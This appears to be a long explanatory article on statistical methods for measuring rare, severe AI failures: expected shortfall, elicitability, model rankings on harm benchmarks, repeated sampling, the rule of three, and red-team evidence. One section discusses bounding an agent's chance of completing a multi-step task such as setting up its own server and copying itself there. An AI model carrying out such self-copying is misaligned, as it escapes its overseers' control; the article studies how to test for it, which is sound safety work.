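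The lower level kept the two rules comparable in ordinary conditions. If losses follow a bell curve, value at risk at 99% is 2.33 standard deviations above the mean, and expected shortfall at 97.5% is 2.34. The two measures differ more when the tail is heavier. For losses with a Pareto distribution in which doubling the threshold divides the probability of exceeding it by four, expected shortfall at 97.5% is 26% higher than value at risk at 99%. The change of rule would also reverse the ranking of the two models, because A scores 1 under both rules while B's score rises from 0 to 4.

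The banking precedent shows that large institutions can adopt a tail statistic as a binding requirement. The 97.5% level may not suit AI, though, because banks observe a profit or loss in money every trading day, and the committee chose the level partly to match a rule that already existed.

The committee kept value at risk for backtesting, in which regulators compare a bank's past forecasts with the results that followed. Value at risk is easy to check this way because, if a bank's 99% forecasts are right, losses should exceed them on about one day in 100.

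### Can anyone check a forecast of expected shortfall?

*Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) raised a more basic objection to expected shortfall. Forecasters usually compare their methods by penalizing each forecast once the outcome is known and averaging the penalties. The comparison is fair only if the penalty suits the quantity they are forecasting. Gneiting simulated 100,000 daily values of a volatile asset. One forecaster knew and forecast each day's true mean, while another always forecast 0.05. Under absolute error, the constant forecast did slightly better, with an average penalty of 0.96 against 0.97, because absolute error favors forecasts of the median, not the mean. Under squared error, which favors forecasts of the mean, the informed forecaster did better, with an average penalty of 5.07 against 7.61.

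A statistic is elicitable if some penalty has its lowest expected value only when the forecaster reports the statistic's true value. The mean is elicitable through squared error, and an exceedance probability is too, because it is the mean of a yes/no outcome. Value at risk is elicitable through a lopsided penalty. At the 99% level, the penalty per unit of error is 99 times as large when the forecast is too low as when it is too high. Gneiting proved that no such penalty exists for expected shortfall, and concluded that it was unclear how to assess and compare forecasts of it.

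*What is the best risk measure in practice?* (2013) traces the proof to the condition that if two distributions share the same value of an elicitable statistic, any mixture of them must share it too. This holds because the expected penalty under a mixture is an average of the expected penalties under its parts, so a forecast that is best for both parts is also best for the mixture.

Expected shortfall doesn't meet this condition. Suppose model C gives one response in 10,000 with a severity of 100 and otherwise does no harm. Its expected shortfall at 99% is 1, the same as model A's. A service that sends half its queries to A and half to C has an expected shortfall of about 1.5, because the worst 1% of its responses includes both C's catastrophes and some of A's frequent small harms. A service can therefore exceed a limit on expected shortfall even if every model it uses meets that limit. A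 limit on the mean or on an exceedance probability doesn't have this problem, because the service's figure is the average of its models' figures.

Tobias Fissler and Johanna Ziegel found a way around Gneiting's result, and he joined them in applying it to banking. In *Expected Shortfall is jointly elicitable with Value at Risk*, Fissler, Ziegel and Gneiting (2015) ask the forecaster for both numbers and score them with a single penalty. Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula helps to explain why this works. Once the forecaster has named a threshold a, the quantity a + max(X − a, 0)/(1 − β) is an ordinary random variable. Its mean is the expected shortfall if a is the true value at risk, and at least as high for any other a. A penalty can therefore test the expected shortfall forecast in much the same way as it would test a forecast of a mean, but the value at risk forecast needs its own test.

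*Elicitability and its Application in Risk Management* (2017) explains that this solution works only for joint forecasts of value at risk and expected shortfall, so a forecaster who reports expected shortfall alone still can't be ranked against others. *Multinomial VaR Backtests* (2016) instead tests value at risk at several levels at once. This checks expected shortfall indirectly, because expected shortfall is roughly the average of those values.

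Fissler and colleagues also separate two tasks that the dispute had treated as one. A regulator needs an elicitable statistic to judge which of two forecasting methods is better, but not to check whether a bank's forecasts are consistent with its losses. In their simulations of 250 trading days, the traditional tests tended to accept a crude method that ignored available information, even though a better-informed method existed. Comparing the two methods' penalties revealed the difference.

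This limits how far Gneiting's objection applies to AI testing. A tester who has scored many responses from two models can compute and compare their expected shortfalls without needing elicitability. The objection applies when someone wants to know which of two predictions of a model's expected shortfall in future use was better. In that case, both predictions should also include value at risk.

### Prompts, responses, users or incidents

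Every statistic in this section also depends on what counts as one outcome, even when the model and the level stay the same. Suppose every prompt to model B has an elicitation probability of 0.1%. B's expected shortfall at 99% is 10 over single responses. If a tester averages a very large number of responses to each prompt, every prompt scores 0.1, so the expected shortfall over prompts is also 0.1. If the tester instead keeps only the worst of ten responses to each prompt, about one prompt in 100 scores 100, and the expected shortfall over prompts is almost 100.

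Now suppose that all of B's harmful responses come from one prompt in 100, each with an elicitation probability of 10%. The expected shortfall over responses is still 10, but the expected shortfall over prompt averages rises from 0.1 to 10. A developer looking for dangerous topics needs the tail over prompts, while a provider estimating how bad individual responses will be needs the tail over responses, with prompts weighted by how often people send them.

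Abhishek and colleagues score one response to each of 901 prompts, so the worst 5% is about 45 responses. Some of these may score badly because the prompt is dangerous, and others because the model happened to give an unusually bad response. Each prompt also counts equally, however often people would ask it. The paper presents its scores as a way to compare models on a fixed test, not as estimates of real-world harm.

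Harm to the worst-off users depends on how failures cluster. If each user sends B 1,000 prompts a year, the average user suffers one catastrophe, or 100 units of harm. If failures are spread randomly across users, the worst-off 1% suffer about 440 units each on average. If all the failures fall on one user in 100, perhaps because those users share a medical condition that the model handles badly, they suffer 10,000 units each on average. The distribution of harm across single responses is the same in both cases.

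A tail average over incidents leaves out frequency, because it includes only cases where harm occurred. It can even rise when a system becomes safer. Suppose a system causes 100 incidents in a year, 90 with a severity of 1 and 10 with a severity of 100. The worst 20% have a mean severity of 50.5. If the developer prevents 80 of the mild incidents, 20 remain, and the mean of the worst 20% rises to 100 although total harm has fallen. An insurer's curve of total annual losses avoids this problem, because each year's total reflects both the number of incidents and their severity.

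## Do tail statistics rank models differently from averages?

The example gives models A and B equal means by design. SHARP, Abhishek and colleagues' comparison of social harm, allows a test on real models. It scored 11 language models on the same 901 prompts about socially sensitive subjects and reports both the mean and the expected shortfall for each.

### SHARP's 11 models

Three judges (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) rated each response without knowing which model wrote it. Their ratings produced four scores between 0 and 1, for bias, unfair treatment of groups, ethical problems and epistemic unreliability, which means unsound or misleading claims. For each score, a formula combined the three judges' views and leaned towards the most severe. The four combined scores, h₁ to h₄, then gave the response's log-risk:

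L = −ln(1 − h₁) − ln(1 − h₂) − ln(1 − h₃) − ln(1 − h₄).

A tiny constant inside each logarithm keeps L finite. A score of 0.5 adds 0.7 to the log-risk, 0.9 adds 2.3 and 0.99 adds 4.6, so the formula spreads out high scores, which bunch together on a capped scale. When Abhishek and colleagues instead combined the four scores into one number capped at 1, the expected shortfall at 95% was between 0.96 and 1 for ten of the 11 models.

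| Model | Mean log-risk | Rank | Expected shortfall, 95% | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.158 | 1 | 1.689 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.449 | 2 | 3.782 | 3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.463 | 3 | 3.499 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.560 | 4 | 3.868 | 4 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.589 | 5 | 3.895 | 5 |
| GPT-4o | 0.748 | 6 | 4.519 | 6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 1.209 | 7 | 5.286 | 7 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 1.296 | 8 | 5.735 | 8 |
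| Mistral Large | 1.322 | 9 | 5.988 | 9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.968 | 10 | 7.934 | 10 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2.154 | 11 | 8.397 | 11 |

These figures don't support Abhishek and colleagues' conclusions that models with similar average risk can differ more than twofold in the tail and that the tail separates models much more widely than the mean does. Among models whose means are within 10% of each other, expected shortfall differs by at most 13%. The worst model's mean is about 14 times the best model's, but its expected shortfall is only five times as high. The tail separates the models more widely only in absolute terms, because every model's values are larger there.

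The two rankings have a rank correlation of 0.99 and differ only in the order of two adjacent models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The 95% confidence intervals for these two models overlap on both statistics, so the swap is weak evidence of a real difference, though overlap doesn't rule one out because both models answered the same prompts. GPT-OSS-120B ranks seventh and DeepSeek Chat eighth on both statistics, yet the paper presents them as a "decision flip", in which the tail changes the choice between two models with similar means.

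One reason for the close agreement is that the worst responses also count toward the mean. The worst 5% of responses contribute about 54% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's total log-risk and 19% of Llama 3.1 405B's.

Other choices in the study changed the ranking at least as much as replacing expected shortfall at 95% with the mean, which reverses the order of one of the 55 pairs of models. According to the rank correlations in the paper, moving the level from 95% to 90% or 97.5% also reverses one pair. Leaving out either the Claude judge or the Gemini judge reverses three.

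The choice of benchmark can matter far more. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) ranked 13 models by their share of unsafe responses under different combinations of benchmark and scoring method. One model, fine-tuned for finance, moved across nine places, and two others moved across six. All three were in the middle of the ranking, where a buyer is most likely to need a close comparison.

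The worst 5% of responses in SHARP is only about 45 responses, too few to show what happens further out in the tail. If a model had a one-in-10,000 chance of a catastrophic failure per response, about 91% of tests with 900 responses, roughly SHARP's size, would contain none.

### One overall shift or a separate failure mode

The mean and tail statistics always rank two models the same way if their severity distributions differ only by a shift or a scale factor. Shifting a model's severity distribution up by c raises its mean, value at risk and expected shortfall by c, and making every severity k times as large makes all three k times as large.

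*Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models* (Nitsure, Mroueh and colleagues, 2023) uses a more general condition called second-order stochastic dominance. In terms of harm, one model dominates another if its expected shortfall is no higher than the other's at every level from 0% to 100%. The expected shortfall at 0% is the mean, so the dominant model's mean harm is also no higher. First-order dominance is stricter and requires the value at risk to be no higher at every level.

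It is hard to establish from a finite sample that one model dominates another at every level, so Nitsure and colleagues measure how far each pair of models departs from dominance. For each model, they plot the total score of its worst responses as the share included grows from 0% to 100%. They then compute the fraction of the squared gap between the two curves that comes from places where the first model does worse. The result ranges from 0, if the first model dominates the second, to 1, if the second dominates the first. They rank the models by their average result against all the others.

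They tried this on 12 models and 5,000 instructions, with eight automatic measures of how well each response followed its instruction. Flan-T5, an older Google model, came sixth by mean win rate but last by second-order dominance. The top four models were the same under both methods, but in a different order.

Mean win rate, however, differs from a mean score because it measures how often a model beats its rivals and ignores the margin. A model that wins narrowly six times in ten and loses badly the other four has a good win rate but may have a poor mean score. Flan-T5's fall is therefore a good reason not to rank models by win rate, but it doesn't show that a mean score would have missed the problem. The scores also measured quality rather than harm. In a separate toxicity test of five models, first-order and second-order dominance gave the same ranking on the full set of prompts. The choice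 of prompts affected the ranking more. MPT-30B ranked as least toxic on toxic prompts, and Llama 2 7B ranked as least toxic on harmless ones.

The mean and the tail can rank models differently when one model has a rare failure mode separate from its ordinary failures. Suppose model D gives a response with a severity of 1 in 10% of cases and a severity of 20 in 0.1%, while model E gives a severity of 1 in 15% of cases and nothing worse. D has the lower mean, 0.12 against 0.15, but the higher expected shortfall, 1.38 against 1 at the 95% level and 2.9 against 1 at the 99% level. D is safer in its ordinary behaviour but more dangerous at the extreme, so an overall shift in severity can't explain the difference between the models. A developer could produce something like D by training a model to refuse common harmful requests while overlooking an unusual kind.

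A test could easily miss even this reversal. In 901 responses, D has a 41% chance of producing no failure of severity 20, and its measured expected shortfall at 95% would then almost certainly be 1, the same as E's.

### What would show a real reversal

To show a separate failure mode, a tester must find one model with a lower mean and a higher expected shortfall than another, with both differences larger than chance would explain. To check a difference against chance when the models answer the same prompts, the tester can repeatedly resample the prompts and recompute the difference. Abhishek and colleagues did this for expected shortfall and could distinguish 44 of their 55 pairs of models at the 95% level. The pairs they couldn't distinguish were mostly ranked close together.

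A reversal should also appear on fresh prompts, because a tester with 55 pairs and a free choice of tail level will probably find some reversals by chance. The result also shouldn't depend on a few lucky or unlucky cases. *Position* (2026), a paper on claims that one model outperforms another, recommends counting how many datasets a tester must remove before a ranking reverses. The same check works for individual prompts, and it's especially useful in the tail, where one extreme response can decide the result.

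The content of the worst responses provides further evidence, because a model with a separate failure mode should fail in a way that the other doesn't. SHARP allows a rough check by dividing each model's tail log-risk among the four kinds of harm. The divisions are almost identical for the two models that swapped places. Bias accounts for 25% of the tail log-risk of Gemini 1.5 Pro and 26% of that of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and epistemic unreliability accounts for 31% and 33%. These figures don't suggest that either model has a failure mode of its own.

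Gemini 2.5 Pro's tail has a different mix of failures, with 35% from bias and 18% from epistemic unreliability, yet both statistics rank it behind Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The kinds of failure in the tail can therefore differ between models without changing their ranking. A developer deciding what to fix would learn more from this breakdown than from the expected shortfall alone.

### Sampling the same prompt many times

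With one response per prompt, SHARP can't separate dangerous prompts from unlucky responses. Repeated sampling can.

In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) gave 876 harmful prompts to four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters and collected 20 responses to each prompt, five at each of four temperatures. A judge labelled every response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of prompts received more than one label. At a temperature of zero, where the model always picks the most likely next token, 5% to 12% still received more than one. Larsen attributes this to small differences in how the hardware does arithmetic and to noise in the judge's labels.

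The results seem to include a reversal, since the most stable model, Gemma 3 12B, also refused least often. Its label changed on 18.4% of prompts, and it refused in 78.5% of responses. For Qwen 3 8B, the figures were 27.7% and 92.5%. But Larsen's index measures stability, not harm. It is the share of a prompt's responses that carry the most common label, so a model that complied with every harmful request would get a perfect score.

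Much of the instability was also in areas where the harm is debatable. Of 112 requests about copyrighted material, 89% were unstable, meaning fewer than 16 of the 20 responses had the same label. None of the 15 self-harm prompts was unstable.

*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) tested four models on the same 90 prompts at a temperature of zero, using a shallow test with three responses per prompt and a deep test with 100. Gemma 3N E4B and GPT-OSS-20B scored 0.978 and 0.989 out of 1 in the shallow test. In the deep test, they failed in 19.5% and 7.8% of responses. Broadwater concludes that shallow testing can hide meaningful differences between models.

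Both tests rank GPT-OSS-20B as safer, so this pair shows no reversal. The number of responses per prompt cannot explain the gap between the scores, because averaging three responses instead of 100 makes the estimate noisier but does not change its expected value.

Part of the gap comes from the scoring. A reply that hedges without clearly refusing earns half marks in the shallow test but counts as a full failure in the deep one. Applying the shallow scoring to the deep test's labels gives Gemma about 0.88 and GPT-OSS-20B about 0.92. Gemma's score is still 0.10 below its published shallow score, and chance variation in a test of that size would typically be less than 0.02. Some other difference in how the study judged or combined the responses probably accounts for the rest.

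A shorter account of the same study, *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026), reports that three responses per prompt already gave failure rates of about 7% to 11% for three models and 31.9% for the fourth. It also says that sampling more responses per prompt changes how the models rank, but it gives no rankings to support this.

The definition of failure greatly affected the comparison. When only harmful responses counted as failures, Gemma failed 4.3 times as often as GPT-OSS-20B. Adding replies that didn't clearly refuse raised the ratio to 11.4, and adding incoherent text, which only GPT-OSS-20B produced in any quantity, lowered it to 2.5.

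Deep sampling is still useful for estimating each prompt's elicitation probability. A hundred responses can reveal a prompt that fails 5% of the time, whereas three would miss it 86% of the time. Much smaller probabilities need other methods. For example, *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* constructs an unsafe model to help estimate how likely the worst harmful responses are.

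### Right once or right every time

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested 18 recent models on questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The test measures accuracy, not harm, but it includes both an average and a kind of worst-case score. Its 544 prompts form 136 families, each with four versions of the same task. Kelly and colleagues sampled six responses to every prompt and used them to estimate the accuracy of a single response and the chance that 16 responses, four to each prompt in a family, would all be correct. One error fails the family, so the second score depends on the worst of the 16 responses.

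The five best models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on one try, but their average on the stricter measure was 86%. The two measures rank all 18 models almost identically, with only two swaps, both between neighbours whose scores are within the margin of error. For example, GPT-6.1 Sol scored higher than Gemini 4 Carbon on one try (96.1% to 95.6%) but lower on the stricter measure (79.1% to 80.5%).

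The gaps between models did grow. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 percentage points on one try and by 29.4 points when all 16 responses had to be correct. Kelly and colleagues note that this is expected, because small error rates compound over 16 responses. The relative gap grew modestly, with Opus 5.5 making 4.0 times as many errors as Astra on single responses and failing 4.9 times as many families when all 16 had to be correct.

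The stricter score also depends on how errors cluster, so two models with the same average could have very different worst-case scores. If a model with 97% accuracy made its errors independently, it would get all 16 responses right 61% of the time. If it instead always failed the same 3% of prompts, with no more than one in any family, it would succeed in 88% of families.

The real models' errors clustered on particular prompts. If the errors had been independent, Astra would have scored about 70% and Opus 5.5 about 23%, but they scored 92.4% and 63.0%. On average, about half of a model's shortfall from a perfect score came from prompts it failed all six times.

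Different models also tended to fail the same prompts. In one family of spatial reasoning questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version, while the other three versions caused few errors. When models share most of their difficult prompts and differ mainly in how many they fail, average and worst-case scores will usually rank them similarly.

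## How many tests does it take to show that a severe failure is rare?

A clean result, in which no response was harmful, cannot show that a model never fails, but it does limit how often the model is likely to fail. Suppose each response has the same probability p of being a severe failure, independently of the others. The chance that n responses contain no failure is then (1 − p)^n, which falls as p rises. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance has fallen to 5%:

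(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and ln(0.05) is about −3, so the bound is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Responses, all clean | 95% upper bound on p | Chance of a clean result if p is 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 313 | 0.95%, or 1 in 105 | 73.1% |
| 520 | 0.57%, or 1 in 174 | 59.4% |
| 10,000 | 0.03%, or 1 in 3,300 | 0.005% |
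| 3 million | 0.0001%, or 1 in a million | practically zero |

The two smallest tests match the sizes of StrongREJECT and AdvBench, two public sets of harmful requests. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates that a model that fails once in 1,000 responses has a 73.1% chance of passing all 313 prompts in a test. Even 3 million responses without a failure can't rule out a failure rate just under one in a million, and a model with that rate would still fail often in a large deployment.

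The 95% means that if p were above the bound, fewer than 5% of such tests would find no severe failures. It is not the probability that p lies below the bound.

The rule of three approximates the zero-failure case of the Clopper-Pearson interval, which gives exact limits for any number of failures. After k failures, the upper limit is the failure rate p at which a test would produce k or fewer failures only 5% of the time. For 520 responses, the limit is 0.57% after no failures, 0.9% after one and 1.2% after two. Many published intervals are two-sided and allow 2.5% for error at each end, which raises the upper limit after no failures to about 3.7/n.

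A 5% chance of error may be too high for a catastrophic failure. Ahn, Juneja and colleagues (2025) point out in *Data-Driven Estimation of Tail Probabilities Under Varying Distributional Assumptions* that a cautious planner would assume the worst whenever the estimate is wrong, so the 5% can outweigh an estimated risk of one in a million. Cutting the chance of error from 5% to one in a million takes only 4.6 times as many clean responses, whereas making the bound ten times lower takes ten times as many.

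### How far a clean result should change someone's mind

Kaur thinks some critics have gone too far in treating safety benchmarks as nearly worthless, and uses a likelihood ratio to work out what they can establish. Suppose a dangerous model fails at rate p and an acceptable one at half that rate. The likelihood ratio of a clean result is its probability under the dangerous model divided by its probability under the acceptable one:

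Λ = [(1 − p)/(1 − p/2)]^n.

Multiplying the earlier odds that the model is dangerous by Λ gives the new odds. With 520 prompts and p = 1%, Λ is 0.07, so someone who began at 50% should now put the chance that the model is dangerous at about 7%. With p = 0.1%, Λ is 0.77, and the chance falls only to 44%.

A tester needs about 2 ln(1/τ)/p clean responses to multiply the odds by τ or less. A tenfold reduction takes 458 prompts when p is 1% and about 46,000 when p is one in 10,000. Kaur's two theorems apply this formula to a tester who can run at most N prompts. A clean result within that limit can reduce the odds by the required factor if p is above roughly 2 ln(1/τ)/N, but not if p is below it. When N is 100,000 and the tester wants to halve the odds, this threshold is about one in 72,000.

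As Kaur acknowledges, the mathematics is elementary. The boundary depends on the tester's budget. If generating and judging a response costs one cent, 3 million responses cost $30,000, which a large developer can afford. Changing the acceptable rate makes less difference, since the required number of prompts would only halve even if an acceptable model never failed.

Both theorems assume approximately independent trials and a fixed scoring rule. A stricter judge that also flags borderline responses raises p, which can make a category of harm common enough to test for. A test that finds no failures then applies to a broader class of failures.

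Kaur also compares a clean result with a test that finds exactly one failure. With 520 prompts, the two are equally strong evidence when p is 1.33 in 1,000, and the clean result is stronger when p is higher. One bit of evidence doubles or halves the odds. At p = 1%, the clean result provides 3.8 bits and the single failure provides 2.8.

A clean result rarely outweighs a discovered danger. At a 1% failure rate, a tester should expect about five failures in 520 responses, so finding only one is evidence that the model is safer. A single failure is evidence of the higher rate only when p is below 2.67 in 1,000, so a clean result outweighs evidence of danger only when p is between 1.33 and 2.67 in 1,000. At much lower rates, a clean result provides almost no evidence, while a single failure provides nearly one bit. A reproducible failure also proves that the model can fail in that way, and no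 number of clean responses can prove that it can't.

Kaur's audit applies this arithmetic to eight evaluation suites. If a model fails in 1% of responses, a suite needs 299 prompts to have a more than 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, and seven of the suites have that many. If the model fails in one of 1,000 responses, the suite needs about 3,000 prompts, and the largest has 2,100. Comparing two models takes more prompts. If one fails in 1% of responses and the other in 0.5%, a tester needs about 3,700 prompts per model for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With the eight suites, the chance of detecting it ranges from 15% to 59%.

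The audit uses only the size of each suite and assumes the same failure rates for all of them, though one suite measures how often models refuse harmless requests and another is a multiple-choice test of knowledge. The results are a good guide to how much a given number of prompts can show, but they don't rank the suites by quality.

A skilled attack can provide far more evidence per trial than a fixed list of prompts. In one of Kaur's hypothetical cases, a red-teaming campaign would succeed with probability 90% against a dangerous model and 10% against an acceptable one. If the campaign fails, the odds that the model is dangerous fall by a factor of nine. Getting the same reduction from a fixed list would take about 4,400 clean prompts at a failure rate of one in 1,000. But if the campaign would also succeed against an acceptable model 85% of the time, its failure cuts the odds by only a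 third. Testers therefore need to try the same attack on models they already know to be dangerous or acceptable. They should also count a whole campaign as one trial, however many prompts it contains, because the attacker chooses each prompt in light of the last response.

### What aircraft and cars have already taught

Aviation engineers ran into the same limit decades ago. A common requirement for civil airliners is fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, argue that this isn't excessive, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

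Also in 1993, Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long a test would have to last. If software has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, it fails on average once every 10 billion hours. A tester running one copy would wait an average of 1.14 million years for the first failure, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

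Fixing bugs and extrapolating the improvement doesn't avoid the problem. Butler and Finelli fitted a trend to the failure rates of six programs as programmers removed their bugs. Even if the trend held exactly, finding the last bug that had to be removed would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program.

Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar conclusion by asking what an observer should believe after a test with no failures. If the observer initially treats every failure rate as equally likely, then after s hours without a failure, the chance of another t hours without one is s/(s + t). A thousand clean hours therefore give an even chance of another thousand, and an even chance of a billion clean hours requires a billion hours of testing. By the same calculation, after a language model gives 10,000 clean responses, the chance that the next million will also be clean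 is about 1%.

An observer with good reason to expect high reliability can be more optimistic. Littlewood and Strigini considered a development method that has succeeded in all n of its earlier projects. If we initially know nothing about the method's success rate, the chance that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2), which is 92% after ten successes. That is still far from the confidence that safety-critical software requires, and it applies only if the new project resembles the old ones. A fix can also introduce a new fault, and the only way Littlewood and Strigini see to rule this out is another long period without failures. A developer who retrains a model after finding a harmful response has a similar reason not to count all the earlier clean results as evidence about the new version.

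These calculations don't transfer directly to language models, because the amount of testing needed depends on the number of inputs, not hours. Flight control software receives ten or more inputs a second, and Butler and Finelli saw little hope of testing it faster than real time. A system that received one input a day and took a tenth of a second to test could meet the same standard after 1.3 years of testing. Testers of language models have an advantage over aviation engineers because they can run many copies of a model at once. But providers answer so many queries that a limit of one severe failure a year may require a failure rate per query far below one in a billion.

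Self-driving cars would need years of test driving before release to show that their fatal crashes are rare. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research organization RAND, Kalra and Paddock used the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles as their benchmark. Self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their rate was no higher. This is the rule of three again, since human drivers would cause three deaths on average over that distance. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover it. Estimating the cars' death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet.

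By the end of June 2026, the robotaxi company Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, close to RAND's 275 million. Those miles came from its passenger service, so this evidence was available only after release. In Waymo's own analysis of more than 270 million miles, its cars had 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers and 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or worse. In RAND's figures, reported injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so measuring the injury rate takes far fewer miles.

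### When 520 prompts count as fewer

The rule of three assumes that each new prompt is an independent chance to find a failure, which isn't true of near-duplicates. *Intent Laundering* (2026) measured how similar the prompts in AdvBench are to one another. At a strict similarity threshold of 0.95, more than 45% were nearly identical to another prompt. At a looser threshold of 0.85, only about 11% were unique, compared with nearly 94% of an equally large sample of school mathematics problems.

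In the extreme case, 520 prompts consist of 52 groups of ten, and the model fails on either every prompt in a group or none. The test then contains only 52 independent trials, and if it finds no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is 5.6% instead of 0.57%.

The prompts in a group are usually only partly alike. Survey statisticians divide the sample size by the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average group size and ρ is the correlation between two results from the same group. For groups of 25 with a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 3.4, which reduces 520 prompts to an effective sample of 153. The rule of three then gives an upper bound of about 2% on the failure rate.

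Kaur warns that this is only an approximation and recommends a beta-binomial model, in which each group has its own failure rate drawn from a common distribution. With the same group size and correlation, that model gives a bound of about 1.2%, so the design effect overstates the loss here, but both figures are at least twice the nominal bound. A test with no failures can't be used to estimate ρ, because every group scores zero. The tester has to take an estimate from another model or another kind of failure, or assume a cautious value.

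Repeated responses to one prompt also form a group. Sampling 520 prompts 6,000 times each gives more than 3 million responses, but it can't show that fewer than one prompt in a million is dangerous. Even if one in every 300 prompts always makes the model fail, there is an 18% chance that the 520 include none of them.

Kaur gives an example from Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2. Anthropic sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts and reported that four prompts drew a response more harmful than a standard refusal. That gives a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of such prompts. The share of harmful responses can't be calculated, because the card doesn't include the number of harmful responses among the 1,640 sampled.

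Expected shortfall often depends on even fewer observations. For example, Model B's expected shortfall at 99% is 10, all of it from the one response in 1,000 with a severity of 100. About 37% of tests with 1,000 responses would contain no catastrophe and give an estimate of 0. Another 37% would contain one and give the correct figure, and the remaining 26% would give 20 or more.

By Kalra and Paddock's formula, estimating a rate to within 20% with 95% confidence takes (1.96/0.2)², or about 96, observed events. B's estimated expected shortfall is proportional to the number of catastrophes in the test, so estimating it that precisely would take about 96,000 responses. Estimating B's average harm over all responses would take just as many, because the same catastrophes determine the mean.

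### Dangerous tasks with several steps

Some of the most severe outcomes require an AI agent to complete several steps, such as setting up its own server and then copying itself there. Agents rarely complete every step, so testers sometimes divide the task into milestones and start the agent from a prepared state before each one. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) studies what a clean result at every milestone implies about an agent that can keep trying.

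The number of tests needed depends on how much progress the agent loses when an attempt fails. Suppose the agent must pass k milestones, and each attempt at a milestone succeeds with a small probability p. If every failure sends the agent back to the start, it has to pass all k in a row, and its chance of finishing within B attempts is about Bp^k. If it keeps its progress, the chance is about (Bp)^k/k!, which grows much faster with B.

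Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues applied this to a published test of Google's Gemini 1.0 models on a task with four milestones, where the models had failed all ten attempts at each milestone. They asked how many attempts an agent could make before its chance of finishing the task might exceed 1%, at 97.5% confidence. The answer is 169 if each failure sends the agent back to the start, or 185 with a computer-assisted proof, but only ten if the agent keeps its progress.

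The figure of 169 comes from bounding the chance of four successes in a row. At this confidence level, the product of the four success probabilities is highest when each is 8.8%, which makes the chance of passing all four milestones in a row about six in 100,000. A run of four successes can begin at B − 3 places within B attempts, so the chance of finishing is at most B − 3 times that figure. This bound stays below 1% until B exceeds 169.

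Testing milestones separately can give a much tighter bound from the same number of attempts. If an agent failed all 40 attempts at the complete task, the upper bound on its chance of success in a single run would be 8.8%, about 1,500 times higher than the bound from 40 failed attempts at separate milestones. But the milestone bound is valid only if the success rates measured from prepared states still limit the agent's chances in a real run, whatever has happened earlier in that run. If one hidden factor decides whether the agent can pass all the milestones, success at the first makes success at the others certain, and the chance of finishing could be 8.8%. The agent must also have no way to reach its goal without passing the milestones. The test doesn't check either condition, and Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues cite earlier work in which estimates from milestones understated how often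 agents completed whole tasks.

The number of tests needed also grows quickly when the agent can keep its progress. To show that the chance of finishing a four-milestone task within a million attempts is at most one in 10,000, a tester needs about 1,200 clean results if failed attempts erase all progress and 16 million if they erase none. Agents that save their work in files may be closer to the second case.

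### What knowing the shape of the distribution would save

A tester who only counts failures ignores how severe the milder responses were. If severity follows a known type of distribution, those milder responses can help the tester estimate how often severe failures happen, using far fewer tests. Importance sampling can also reduce the number of tests, by making failures more common during testing and then correcting the estimated failure rate to account for that.

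Ahn and colleagues compared counting with curve fitting. To estimate a probability p to within 10% with 95% confidence, counting takes about 480/p samples, or 480 million when p is one in a million. If the tester knows that the data follow a normal, exponential or Pareto distribution and only has to estimate its parameters, the number of samples needed grows in proportion to log²(1/p). For the exponential and Pareto cases, their formula guarantees the same accuracy with about 150,000 samples when p is one in a million.

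The exponential distribution shows where the square comes from. The chance of exceeding a severity x is p = e^(−λx), so ln(1/p) = λx. All n observations help to estimate λ, so the estimate has a relative error of about 1/√n. That error changes ln(1/p) by about ln(1/p)/√n, which is also approximately the relative error in p. Keeping the relative error in p below δ therefore takes a number of observations proportional to ln²(1/p)/δ². Making the event 1,000 times rarer, from one in 1,000 to one in a million, multiplies that number by only four.

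The saving in tests depends on choosing the right family of curves. Ahn and colleagues give the example of a dataset with a mean of 10 and a variance of 2. A bell curve puts the chance of a value above 16.3 at about four in a million, while a generalized Pareto distribution fitted to the same data puts it about 1,000 times higher. More data reduces the error in the parameters but doesn't correct a wrong choice of curve. Checking that choice far into the tail requires the rare observations that the method was meant to do without.

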